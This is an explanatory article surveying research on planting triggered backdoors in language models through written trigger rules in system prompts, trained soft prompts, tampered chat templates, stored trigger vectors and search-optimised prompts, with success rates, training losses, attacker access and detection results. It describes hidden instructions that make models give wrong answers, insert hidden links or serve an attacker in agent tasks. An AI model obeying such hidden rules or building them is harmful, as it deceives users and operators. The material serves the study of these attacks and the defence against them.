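# Why learned soft prompts can implant triggered behaviour more reliably than written instructions

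## Text prompts, soft prompts and triggered behaviour

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might label film reviews correctly except when they contain a particular odd word, which makes it label them positive.

The older way to plant a triggered behaviour is to train it into the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned from data. An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and use the prompt, the material placed before the user's input. The prompt may be ordinary language, such as a sentence telling the model what to do when a trigger word appears. It may also be a short run of numbers that an optimisation program has adjusted until they produce the behaviour, and these numbers need not correspond to any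 words.

### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers (a vector). *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps as two functions, one that turns text into tokens t₁ … tₙ and one that turns those tokens into vectors e₁ … eₙ. The model uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

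After the lookup, the model only does arithmetic on vectors, and that arithmetic works just as well on a vector that didn't come from the table. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, likewise says that a model can process embeddings that match nothing in its vocabulary.

A text prompt consists of vocabulary tokens, which the model converts to vectors using its embedding table. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* gives the simple example of putting a question about whether a film review is positive or negative before the review, so that the model's continuation serves as the classification. A text prompt that a person writes in plain language is a written instruction. Automated search can also find text prompts, which sometimes look odd and are usually called optimised text.

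A model trained only to continue text often fails to do what a prompt asks. Li and Liang (2021) noted in *Prefix-Tuning* that GPT-2 and BART could not act on a plain request to summarise a table, though the larger GPT-3 could. Developers now add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *BadTemplate* that this stage relies on a chat template, a small program that wraps each message in markers for its role. The roles are usually the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. Instruction tuning improves a model's instruction-following ability, which is how reliably it does what a text prompt tells it to do. A backdoor written in words depends on that ability because the model processes it as another instruction.

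### The soft prompt

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a retrained copy for each. They were not designing an attack. They froze the model's weights and trained only a few vectors placed in front of the input. Each retrained copy of their largest model would have required storing 11 billion numbers, while five vectors of 4,096 numbers each required only 20,480.

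Without a prompt, the model receives E(x), the embeddings of the input x. Prompt tuning, as Lester and colleagues named their method, changes this to

[p₁ … pₘ; E(x)]

where p₁ to pₘ are the soft prompt. The vectors start out as random numbers or as copies of real word embeddings. For a training example with input x and desired output y, the program runs the frozen model on the longer sequence and reads off the probability of y. The loss is

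L = −log Pr(y | [p₁ … pₘ; E(x)])

which is small when the model gives y a high probability. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network, then works back through the frozen layers to find how L would change if each number in the prompt changed slightly. Every vector takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

pⱼ ← pⱼ − η · ∂L/∂pⱼ

with η the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples is gradient descent, and only the vectors p move.

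Text prompts can't be adjusted in such small steps because tokens are discrete, so a search over text has to swap whole tokens and test the result. Wang and colleagues list a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens for Mistral-Small, one of their models. A text prompt for that model therefore has 32,768 options at each position, while a soft prompt can use any point in the embedding space.

Every token has an embedding, so every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt of the same length. The best soft prompt of m vectors therefore has a training loss no higher than that of the best text prompt of m tokens. Li and Liang use this reasoning to treat trained input vectors as an upper bound on how well any search over words could do. The bound compares only the best possible prompts of equal length, but gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt, and a written instruction can be longer. The bound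 also covers only the training examples, so it guarantees nothing about new inputs.

Li and Liang's own method, prefix-tuning, places trained vectors at every layer of the model. They rank text as the least expressive option, trained input vectors as more expressive, and vectors at every layer as the most expressive. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), n positions with d numbers each take n × d numbers at the input, but L × n × d across L layers. Unlike a soft prompt, a learned prefix also requires access to the model's internal layers. Researchers still use the input-only version. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses the same formula as Lester and colleagues, with the vectors initialized from the embeddings of a text prompt, and applies it to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

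Nobody can check a soft prompt by reading it. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each learned vector and found clusters of related words, but the sequences as a whole made little sense.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

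Suppose a tester gives a sentiment classifier 100 ordinary reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, and it labels 92 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then inserts the trigger into the 50 negative reviews, and the classifier labels 47 of them positive, as the attacker wants. The attack success rate is 47/50, or 94%.

A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, higher than the real backdoor's, but its clean accuracy is 50%. It has no backdoor and is simply broken. A success rate therefore means little unless we also compare the model's clean accuracy before and after tampering.

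Published success rates also have different baselines. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) excludes from the triggered set any input that already belongs to the attacker's target class. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes such inputs, as do Wang and colleagues. Suppose the target class is positive, and a classifier without a backdoor mislabels 4 of 50 positive reviews and 4 of 50 negative ones. Its success rate is 4/50, or 8%, if the positive reviews are excluded, and (4 + 46)/100, or 50%, if they are included. When target-class inputs are included, the baseline on a balanced test set is roughly one divided by the number of classes, so a reported 55% shows almost no effect on a two-class task but a strong effect on a fourteen-class task.

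Open-ended text has no label to check, so researchers count, for example, how many outputs match a target sentence or have a target style. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the original and the tampered system, each with and without the trigger. Testing the original system with the trigger shows whether the trigger phrase changes the answers even without tampering.

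### Three ways to make behaviour conditional

A prompt can contain a rule that makes the model's behaviour depend on a trigger. Zhang and colleagues hid a sentence of the form "if the input has this feature, give that answer" among the instructions of a customised assistant. The feature could be a word, a sentence structure or a topic. Du and colleagues trained a soft prompt that contains no sentence but makes the frozen model give the attacker's label when the trigger word is present and the correct label otherwise. In both cases the rule is part of every input, and the model has to detect the trigger and switch its behaviour.

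Yang and colleagues used a learned vector as the trigger, training it to produce the unwanted behaviour whenever it appears in the input. They then stored it in the model's embedding table as the entry for a chosen token, so the lookup puts the vector into the input only when the user's text contains that token. On all other text, the model computes exactly what it did before. Yang and colleagues describe the weights as unchanged, which is true except for the one row of the embedding table that was replaced.

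Ordinary program code can also check for the trigger. Fogel and colleagues altered a chat template so that it searches the user's latest message for a phrase and adds an unconditional instruction to the system prompt only if it finds the phrase. Wang and colleagues also altered chat templates, but theirs insert a written rule into every conversation and the model must check whether the rule applies, so their method belongs with Zhang's.

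"Reliable" means something different in each case. The success rate is the product of how often the condition is detected on triggered inputs and how often the behaviour follows detection. When the rule is written in a prompt, both factors depend on the model, and 95% on each gives about 90% overall. When program code checks the condition, detection is 100%, so a failure means that the model did not follow a direct instruction. When the trigger is a learned vector, the model also has no condition to detect, and a failure means that the vector was too weak for that input.

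A rule that is always in the prompt can also misfire on clean inputs or degrade ordinary answers. The code and the stored vector don't change untriggered inputs, so they cause errors only if the phrase or token appears by chance.

The stored vector encodes no condition, so a high success rate does not show that vectors encode conditions better than sentences do. Testing that would require comparing a soft prompt that encodes a rule with a written instruction that states the same rule, using the same model and trigger.

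### How a backdoor in a prompt differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that the model should treat as data, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys them. The attacker's text has to be in that material each time. To plant a backdoor in a prompt, the attacker alters something beforehand that the system treats as its own instructions, and the victim's ordinary input later supplies the trigger. Fogel and colleagues describe injection as an attempt to give data the status of instructions, which their altered template already has.

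Others use the term more loosely. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026), which covers a security non-profit's list of the main risks to applications built on language models, applies it to any user input that alters a model's intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues use it for strings added to a chat template.

The narrow sense is useful because defences depend on it. Some developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank any found in data. This should help against a hostile web page, but it offers no obvious protection against a backdoor in the system prompt, where the attacker's instructions have the same rank as the operator's.

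### Who can use each route

| Route | What the attacker needs | Does it reach closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Control of the instruction text | Yes |
| Soft prompt that encodes a rule | The model's weights for training, and a victim who loads the vectors | Only if the provider accepts vectors |
| Learned vector stored as a token | An open model file, and victims who download the altered copy | No |
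| Code in a chat template | The template in an open model file that others download | No |
| Image | A model that takes images, and usually the weights of that model or a similar one | Possibly, if the image also works on models other than the one used to make it |

Every deployed model accepts text prompts. Wang and colleagues could not edit the templates of closed models, so they put the same rule in the system prompt. An outside attacker normally cannot edit the system prompt of someone else's product, but can create a customised assistant and write its instructions. OpenAI had confirmed more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that such platforms usually hide the instructions from end users, which protects the developer's work but also conceals any backdoor.

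Soft prompts are vectors, so they must enter the model without passing through the tokenizer. vLLM accepts them only if the operator enables the feature, and its developers advise doing so only for trusted users because badly shaped input may crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* lists access to the model's embedding layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite. Training a soft prompt requires more access than using one, because gradients must pass back through the model's weights. An attacker can do the training privately on an open model and publish the result. In the scenario Du and colleagues describe, the victim downloads a ready-made prompt from a public site and loads it.

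Images are the exception to the need for special access. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* lists multimodal encoders, which convert images and other media into vectors, as one source of embeddings that can replace tokens. In many models that accept pictures, these vectors enter the same sequence as the word embeddings. Pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so gradient descent can adjust a picture much as it adjusts a soft prompt. Anyone who can upload a file can then submit the adjusted picture.

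## Trigger rules written in plain language

The simplest way to plant a triggered behaviour is to write the rule as a sentence and rely on the model to apply it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works by hiding such rules in the instructions of customised assistants.

### The 2024 experiments

Each prompt contained, in order, a task instruction listing the possible labels, the hidden rule, four correctly labelled examples and the text to classify. The model generated its answer as free text, so it could also fail by producing something that was not a label.

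The team used five datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), spam and legitimate text messages (SMS), news items on four topics (AGNews), descriptions of things in 14 categories such as companies and plants (DBPedia), and reviews of six kinds of Amazon product. Texts average about 20 words in the film reviews and 92 in the Amazon reviews. Three of the six models were open (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) and three were commercial (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku).

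For the word trigger, the researchers put a short meaningless word at the start of the text. For the syntax trigger, they used a paraphrasing program to rewrite the text so that it opened with a subordinate clause. The rule described how to recognise this structure, with a few sample words, instead of naming it. The topic trigger needed no change to the text. Here the model's task was to judge sentiment, and the rule assigned the same sentiment label to every text on one topic. Since this takes two judgements, the prompt instructed the model to write the topic before the sentiment, and the examples showed both.

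All six models followed the word rule on every triggered text message. Results varied more between models when the texts or the lists of labels were longer. On Amazon reviews, the word rule worked 99.6% to 100% of the time for Claude 3 Haiku but only 29.3% to 48.6% of the time for Mixtral, depending on which label the rule specified. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than five points. One exception was Claude's accuracy on text messages, which fell from 94.3% to 83.5% under one of the word rules.

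The effect of the trigger type is clearest on DBPedia. The ranges below cover the different answers the rules required and, in the last column, the topics as well.

| Model | Word trigger | Syntax trigger | Topic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 57.4–89.1% | 38.1–59.0% | 95.5–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.8–87.6% | 62.6–75.3% | 89.0–100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 84.2–90.1% | 57.3–82.6% | 90.5–100% |
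| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.9–100% | 77.3–79.5% | 97.0–100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.9–100% | 85.1–91.9% | 94.0–100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.4–99.9% | 94.6–96.7% | 92.0–100% |
| Expected by chance | 7.1% | 7.1% | 50% |

Claude 3 Haiku followed the syntax rule about 95% of the time, so most of the paraphrased texts must have had the intended structure. Faulty paraphrases therefore cannot explain why LLaMA2 stayed below 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2 may have been unable to follow the more complex rule, and that listing 14 labels lengthens the prompt and leads to more answers outside the list.

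The last column complicates the first explanation, because LLaMA2 followed the topic rule at least 95.5% of the time even though the researchers consider it the most complex. Part of the gap is due to chance, since the sentiment task had only two possible answers. But the prompt also made the model write down the topic before answering, so checking the rule's condition became a separate step. The experiments don't show how much each contributed.

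Topic rules failed when the topic was poorly chosen. When the rule applied to "legitimate" text messages, LLaMA2 scored about 50%, which is chance, and GPT-4 scored only 58.5% and 69.0% for the two possible answers. When it applied to spam, both models scored at least 94%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models being bad at spam detection, but GPT-4 classified 97.3% of the messages correctly when spam detection was its task. A more likely explanation is that "legitimate" is not really a topic, so the rule's condition made little sense.

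### Where written rules break down

Several follow-up tests used the Amazon reviews, the longest texts. Moving the trigger word from the start of the review to the end raised Mixtral's success rate from 48.6% to 68.4%. Every model except GPT-4 had its lowest success rate when the trigger word was in the middle. Earlier work also found that language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

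The position of the rule affected even strong models. Moving it to after the examples cut GPT-4's success rate with the word trigger from 99.5% to 59.5% and Mistral's from 91.6% to 51.6%, while Claude 3 Haiku lost only three points and LLaMA2 gained slightly. Zhang and colleagues had expected the rule to work better there because it was closer to the text it applied to. They suggest that models may be accustomed to prompts that begin with instructions, and may differ in how much attention they give to each part of the input.

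An attacker may hide a rule in a long prompt, but weaker models then often fail to apply it. In tests on film reviews, lengthening the prompt from 61 words to 1,084 cut LLaMA2's success rate from 96.7% to 48.3%, which is no better than chance, and GPT-3.5's from 99.8% to 80.6%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed above 99%.

Without labelled examples, most models scored close to zero on the topic rule, in both success rate and clean accuracy. They probably failed to use the expected answer format, so these scores are weak evidence about the rule itself. Varying the number of examples from two to eight made little difference.

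Adding examples of the rule in action made it less effective. When two of eight examples contained the trigger and the attacker's label, GPT-3.5's success rate with the word trigger fell from 99.2% to 47.8%. On film reviews, examples without any written rule produced success rates of 39.5% to 53.0%, around the 50% expected by chance, compared with 89.5% to 100% for the written rule.

### Newer models

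Wang and colleagues tested nine newer models on the same datasets, using a chat template to put the rule in the system prompt. The trigger was a word in some tests and a whole sentence in others. On three hosted models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2), the success rate was above 97% in every test except GPT-4o mini's two on Amazon reviews, where it was 92.5% and 91.2%.

*SLIP* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a defence, but its measurements of undefended models agree with the results above. DeepSeek-V3 followed a word rule on 100% of triggered film reviews and news items, and a syntax rule on 95.75% of triggered film reviews.

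Results varied widely among the smaller open models. Llama 3.1 70B followed the word rule at least 93.9% of the time on four datasets but only 35.6% of the time on Amazon reviews. On the same reviews, Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, scored 16.6%, which is chance level, while DeepSeek-7B, a tenth of the size of the Llama model, reached 78.8%. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suspect that instruction-following ability matters more. They also compressed the three largest open models to save memory, which may have reduced their accuracy.

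Most of the weaknesses found in 2024 reappeared in tests that varied the set-up on Llama 3.1 70B. The trigger worked worst in the middle of the text, and removing the examples lowered the success rate and clean accuracy. The rule worked better at the start of the system prompt than at the end, and better in the system prompt than in the user's message.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a less conspicuous trigger, the writing style of the request. The hidden system prompt told the model to answer helpfully but to insert a fixed piece of text if the request was written in, for example, a biblical style. GPT-4 inserted the text in its answers to 90.0% of the triggered requests.

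This prompt contained three triggered examples, the kind that had lowered success rates in 2024. They did no obvious harm here, perhaps because the prompt also stated what to do when the style was absent and grouped the examples by the rule they illustrated. Wei and colleagues also trained the behaviour into model weights. With the biblical style, the trained backdoor worked at least 97.0% of the time on every model tested and appeared in at most 2.5% of other cases. The 90.0% and 97.0% figures are only a rough guide to what training adds, because the first comes from one model and the second is a minimum over several.

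### Missing the trigger or failing to act on it

When a written rule fails, the success rate doesn't show whether the model missed the trigger or noticed it and didn't act. The chat templates of Fogel and colleagues help separate the two, because program code detects the trigger.

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families. They altered the template so that it added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when the trigger phrase appeared. With the phrase present, average accuracy on 500 factual questions per model fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Accuracy changed by only 1.7 points on average when the phrase was used with the original template, or when the altered template was used without the phrase.

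In nearly all the remaining correct answers, the model detected the trigger but did not carry out the instruction. A few may be failed attempts to answer incorrectly. The models differed greatly in how often they complied. Under the attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-4B answered 67.6% correctly. Larger models usually complied more. In the Llama family, accuracy under the attack fell from 19.2% at 1 billion parameters to 10.2% at 3 billion, 7.2% at 8 billion and 0.2% at 70 billion.

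Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. In another test, the template contained an instruction to include a web link in the answer. Llama 3.1 8B complied 85% of the time when the link was to appear openly, 60% when it had to be hidden in a comment, and never when it had to be encoded. But harder-looking outputs did not always fail more often, as the smallest Llama model produced the encoded link in 80% of cases and the open one in only 39%.

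Models can also overlook a direct instruction. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools for tasks such as banking and travel booking, Fogel and colleagues used a template to add instructions that served the attacker. Mistral-8B carried them out 60.9% of the time, but Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before acting, did so only 19.2% of the time. When the researchers read through Qwen's failures, they found that it rarely refused outright. In about 46% of the failures, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28%, it reached its length limit while still reasoning, and in 15% it got the target account number wrong.

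The tests that leave the condition in the text also provide evidence that models sometimes fail after detecting the trigger. In the 2024 experiments, Mistral was given the same news items with the same trigger word in the same place, but its success rate was 93.5% when the target label was "World" and 68.9% when it was "Technology". Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on DBPedia with Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rate was close to 100% for three target labels and about 50% for a fourth. They suspect that the model knew less about that category. Whatever the cause, it is hard to see why changing the label would make a model worse at spotting the trigger word.

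However, moving the trigger within a review changes the success rate even though the rule and the required answer stay the same, which suggests that the model sometimes fails to detect the trigger. So a written rule can fail because the model misses the trigger or because it detects the trigger but doesn't give the required answer. Which failure is more likely depends on the model and the task.

How reliably a model follows a trigger rule can depend heavily on the task. In 2024 tests of other tasks, Zhang and colleagues used a word trigger that was supposed to make the model reply with a fixed refusal. In translation, all six models did this at least 99.5% of the time. In summarisation, with the same trigger and refusal, the three commercial models still did so every time, but LLaMA2 did so only 62.5% of the time, Mixtral 37.5% and Mistral 27.5%. Since these last three had produced the refusal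 in translation, either they missed the trigger word in the texts they had to summarise or the summarising task took precedence over the rule.

Fogel and colleagues put the condition in code, and Wang and colleagues put it in the text. Neither team tested both versions with the same model and behaviour, which would have isolated the effect of the change. Both did test Llama 3.1 70B, however. The model almost always complied with a direct instruction to answer wrongly. With a conditional rule for Amazon reviews, it succeeded 35.6% of the time for the word trigger and 13.3% for the sentence trigger, which is below the chance rate of 16.7%. This suggests that stating the condition in words can make even a model that follows direct instructions very well less reliable. But the first test used open questions and the second a choice among six labels, so some of the difference may come from the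 task.

### Text found by automated search

A person writing a trigger rule has to guess which wording will work, but a program can produce optimised text by trying many wordings and keeping the best. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) uses this approach to find system prompts that make a model answer one chosen question wrongly. That question, in any phrasing, is the trigger, and the model still answers other questions well.

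The search needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. In the first stage, GPT-4o mini repeatedly rewrites a system prompt. The program tests each version on ten phrasings of the target question and on 20 other questions, then gives GPT-4o mini feedback on the failures. The second stage changes individual words in the best prompt, starting with those that affect the result most. It tries synonyms and small misspellings, and keeps a change only if it improves the combined score for the target and the other questions. The search costs about two dollars per target question.

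Pham and Le then tested the finished prompts on 100 new phrasings of the target question and 1,000 other questions. They measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A successful attack gives a low F1 on the target question and a high F1 on the others.

| Model | Hand-written prompt: target | Hand-written prompt: others | Search: target | Search: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
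| LLaMA2-7B | 54.0 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 96.5 | 85.0 | 32.7 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100 | 52.1 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 56.7 | 34.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

The search reduced F1 on the target question by 20.6 to 71.8 points compared with the hand-written prompts. Its advantage over a well-written trigger rule may be smaller, because most of the hand-written prompts left the target answer almost perfectly correct, as a prompt with no trigger rule would. Pham and Le had used a hand-written prompt to select questions that each model could already answer. A fair test of search against a written rule would need a prompt that identifies the question and instructs the model to give the wrong answer.

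The optimised prompts also lowered F1 on the other questions for five of the six models, by 18.2 points for LLaMA2-13B. Testing each candidate prompt on a larger number of ordinary questions did not recover the loss. Pham and Le think that changing what a model says about one subject inevitably affects its answers on related ones.

The search largely failed on Qwen2.5-7B without the misspellings, but they mattered less in the finished prompt. In a version of the experiment that steered models towards one specific false answer, the researchers had GPT-4o mini correct the optimised prompt's spelling and grammar. DeepSeek-7B's F1 against the false answer on two-choice questions dropped only from 58.9 to 55.8, so much of the effect seems to come from the prompt's meaning. The misspellings may have helped mainly by giving the program many small changes to try, a crude substitute for the small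 steps that gradient descent can take with a soft prompt.

### Detecting and countering written rules

Anyone who can see the prompt has a good chance of finding a written rule if they look for it in individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues inserted a rule into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store of customised assistants, then asked language models whether any single sentence tried to control the output under some condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught every rule, with false alarms on 5.8% and 7.7% of clean prompts. When asked about the prompt as a whole, GPT-4 caught 84.8% of the rules and wrongly flagged 25.3% of clean prompts. Even a 5.8% false alarm rate would be a burden for a large platform, since it could mean up to 174,000 false alarms among 3 million assistants.

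General questions about harm work less well. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times whether each altered chat template contained harmful instructions. In 35 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger type, it never flagged the template. A rule about how to label reviews does not look harmful in itself. Optimised text is also hard to detect, because it need not contain an explicit rule. Pham and Le report that several filters, including one based on GPT-5, detected fewer than 7% of their prompts.

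Users of a customised assistant can usually change only what they send. Telling the model to ignore special instructions helped in some cases, but with a word trigger on GPT-3.5 it lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Wu and colleagues designed a more elaborate prompt that users can send without knowing the trigger or the attacker's chosen answer.

Their method, SLIP, prompts the model to pick out the phrases in the input that matter for the task and to score each from 0 to 100. Each label has its own part of the scale; for film reviews, scores below 50 mean negative and the rest positive. The model then discards scores far from the average and bases its answer on the average of what remains. Suppose a negative review yields two real phrases with scores of 20 and 30, and the trigger word gets 100. The average is 50, so the review would count as positive. Without the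 100, the average is 25 and the answer is negative.

The method relies on a pattern Wu and colleagues noticed in a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained a hidden rule, the model consistently scored phrases containing the trigger in the range of the attacker's label, even when the trigger's meaning was unrelated to that label. The written rule therefore affected the scores of individual phrases as well as the final answer. The model may simply have been applying the rule to the phrase, but this makes the trigger stand out from the genuine evidence.

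Across three models and four kinds of attack on classification tasks, SLIP with worked examples lowered the attacks' average success rate from 90.2% to 25.13% and raised clean accuracy from 84.03% to 87.15%. Without the examples, the success rate fell further, to 21.11%, but clean accuracy dropped to 75.28%. Asking the model to reason step by step left the success rate at 85.0%, and a filter that removes unusual words left it at 59.32%.

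The averages combine very different results for different triggers. With the worked examples, topic rules succeeded at most 14% of the time, while syntax rules still succeeded 39.6% to 60.1% of the time. The method can discard a phrase that contains a trigger word, but a sentence's structure isn't contained in any single phrase.

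## Trigger rules trained into soft prompts

An attacker can also train a trigger rule into a soft prompt without stating the rule. The attacker only needs examples that pair ordinary inputs with their correct answers, and inputs containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants.

### Two aims in one loss

Ordinary prompt tuning lowers the model's error on a single set of examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a second term to the loss:

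L(p) = Σ_C −log Pr(y | [p; E(x)]) + Σ_T −log Pr(t | [p; E(x ⊕ τ)])

Here p is the set of all vectors in the soft prompt, C is the set of clean examples, and T is the set of texts that receive the trigger. x ⊕ τ is the text x with the trigger τ inserted, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The first term is small when the model answers clean inputs correctly, and the second is small when it answers t to triggered inputs.

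*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss of this form. Du and colleagues write the second term as a count of the triggered inputs on which the attack fails. A tiny change in the vectors usually leaves that count the same, so gradient descent can't work on it and training needs a smooth loss like the one above.

A prompt that makes the model answer t to everything would bring the second term close to zero, but the first term penalises it because many clean examples have a different correct answer. To build their training data, Du and colleagues copied texts whose correct label was not t, inserted the trigger into the copies and relabelled them as t, and kept the originals. Each of these texts therefore appears with two different labels, and only the trigger distinguishes the two versions.

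An attacker might train a soft prompt on a negative review and a copy containing the trigger, with "negative" as the target answer for the first and "positive" for the second. If the model gives "positive" the same probability q for both, and "negative" the remaining 1 − q, the loss on the pair is −log(1 − q) − log q, which is never below 2 log 2, or about 1.39. At q = 0.99, the loss is 4.62. If the model instead answers "negative" without the trigger and "positive" with it, with 99% confidence each time, the loss is 0.02. The loss can therefore fall below 1.39 only if the model responds differently to the two reviews. The soft prompt's vectors are the same for every input, so the difference has to come from how the frozen layers combine them with the text.

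The number of triggered examples determines the weight of the second term. When Du and colleagues used about 60 triggered copies with 60,000 film reviews, the attack's success rate was 11.4% to 16.9%, not far above the 6.5% to 10.5% for prompts without a backdoor. About 300 copies were enough for the attack to work well.

### The first poisoned prompts

Du and colleagues trained soft prompts for the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, keeping the models' own weights frozen. These language models date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by current standards. Each model classified a text by filling a gap after it with a word that stood for a class. The trigger was a rare word. The eight datasets covered film reviews, abusive posts, spam and sentence pairs.

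The success rate was at least 99.19% in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. In 22 of them, clean accuracy fell by about one point at most and sometimes rose slightly. The exceptions were T5's two sentence-pair tasks, where clean accuracy fell from 92.53% to 81.36% and from 76.53% to 70.76%. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile because it is built to turn one text into another.

The trigger worked even when the model was bad at the task. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, BERT answered correctly about 54% of the time, little better than guessing, yet the trigger succeeded every time. Linking a rare word to a label is evidently much easier than judging whether one sentence follows from another.

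The position of the trigger made no difference either. On film reviews with T5, the success rate was 100% whether the trigger word came at the start, at the end or at a random place. Written rules were more sensitive to position, but those tests used much longer texts.

A prompt with a single vector was enough for a success rate of 99%. One prompt could also hold five triggers, each linked to a different rating on a five-point scale, with an average success rate of at least 99.27%. With five triggers, T5's ordinary accuracy fell from 55.11% to 41.99%, although Du and colleagues conclude that the added triggers did not harm ordinary accuracy.

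An attacker may not have the victim's data, so the researchers also tested prompts on datasets they had not trained on. RoBERTa's backdoor worked on every triggered film review in the dataset used to train its prompt, but on only 31.1% of those in another dataset, IMDB. A prompt trained on IMDB reached 99.44%, so the backdoor's success depended on how closely the training data matched the victim's.

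Prompts trained on film reviews still had success rates of 83.2% to 100% when used for spam or abuse detection. However, clean accuracy fell as low as 18.1%, so these success rates are weak evidence of a working backdoor.

### Planting a backdoor with few examples

Du and colleagues had more than 2,000 training examples for every task, but people often use prompts because they have very few. Cai and colleagues therefore used only 16 examples per class, or 32 for a two-class task. With so little data, none of four older backdoor methods achieved both a high attack success rate and high accuracy on clean inputs. The two with the highest success rates had clean accuracy of about 50% on two-class tasks and 20% on a six-class task. A model that gave the attacker's answer to nearly every input would score about the same.

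Cai and colleagues chose the trigger more carefully. Their program collects words from the attacker's target class that already push an untouched model towards that class. It then discards words that the model represents similarly to texts from other classes, since linking these words to the attacker's answer would cause errors on clean inputs. A trained component picks the most promising of the remaining triggers for each input.

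In tests on RoBERTa-large with five datasets and two methods of prompt training, the success rate was 89.4% to 99.2%, and clean accuracy was 85.0% to 92.2%. When the program picked among the candidates at random, the success rate fell to between 75.6% and 91.1%. With one of the training methods, skipping the discarding step lowered clean accuracy on the six-class task from 85.5% to 68.1%.

However, Cai and colleagues trained RoBERTa's weights together with the prompt, so these results do not come from a frozen model. In their scenario, a dishonest provider returns the whole tuned model to a customer. They also counted successes only among inputs that the model had first classified correctly, so their rates are not directly comparable with Du and colleagues'.

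Some of the success may also come from the meaning of the trigger words, since the program picked words that already suggested the attacker's class. Testing the same words on an untouched model, as Fogel and colleagues did with their trigger phrase, would show how much of the success comes from meaning alone.

### Optimised text and soft prompts on the same tasks

In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) trained the same kind of backdoor into optimised text and into soft prompts. Their study is the most useful of the three for judging what the vectors themselves contribute, because both kinds of prompt were produced by training rather than written by a person.

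The frozen models were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B. The researchers searched for text prompts with AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them. They trained soft prompts in two ways, with vectors at the input only (Prompt Tuning) and with vectors at every layer (P-Tuning v2).

Yao and colleagues also optimised the trigger, alternating between adjusting the prompt on clean and triggered examples and searching for trigger words that work better with that prompt. The attacker's answer comes from a set of words separate from the task's labels. The model already considered these words likely in that position, which makes the behaviour easier to train.

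The table gives results for LLaMA-7B on three of the six datasets. On MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Success rate, optimised text | Success rate, P-Tuning v2 | Clean accuracy, optimised text | Clean accuracy, P-Tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 100% | 100% | 85.28% | 95.38% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 95.20% | 100% | 80.68% | 90.20% |
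| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 93.20% | 100% | 46.54% | 90.20% |

Across all six datasets, LLaMA's attack success rate was 93.2% to 100% with optimised text and always 100% with the vectors learned by P-Tuning v2. Clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger) differed much more. It was 46.5% to 85.3% with text and 87.7% to 95.4% with vectors, so the vectors' main advantage was that the model could still do its ordinary task.

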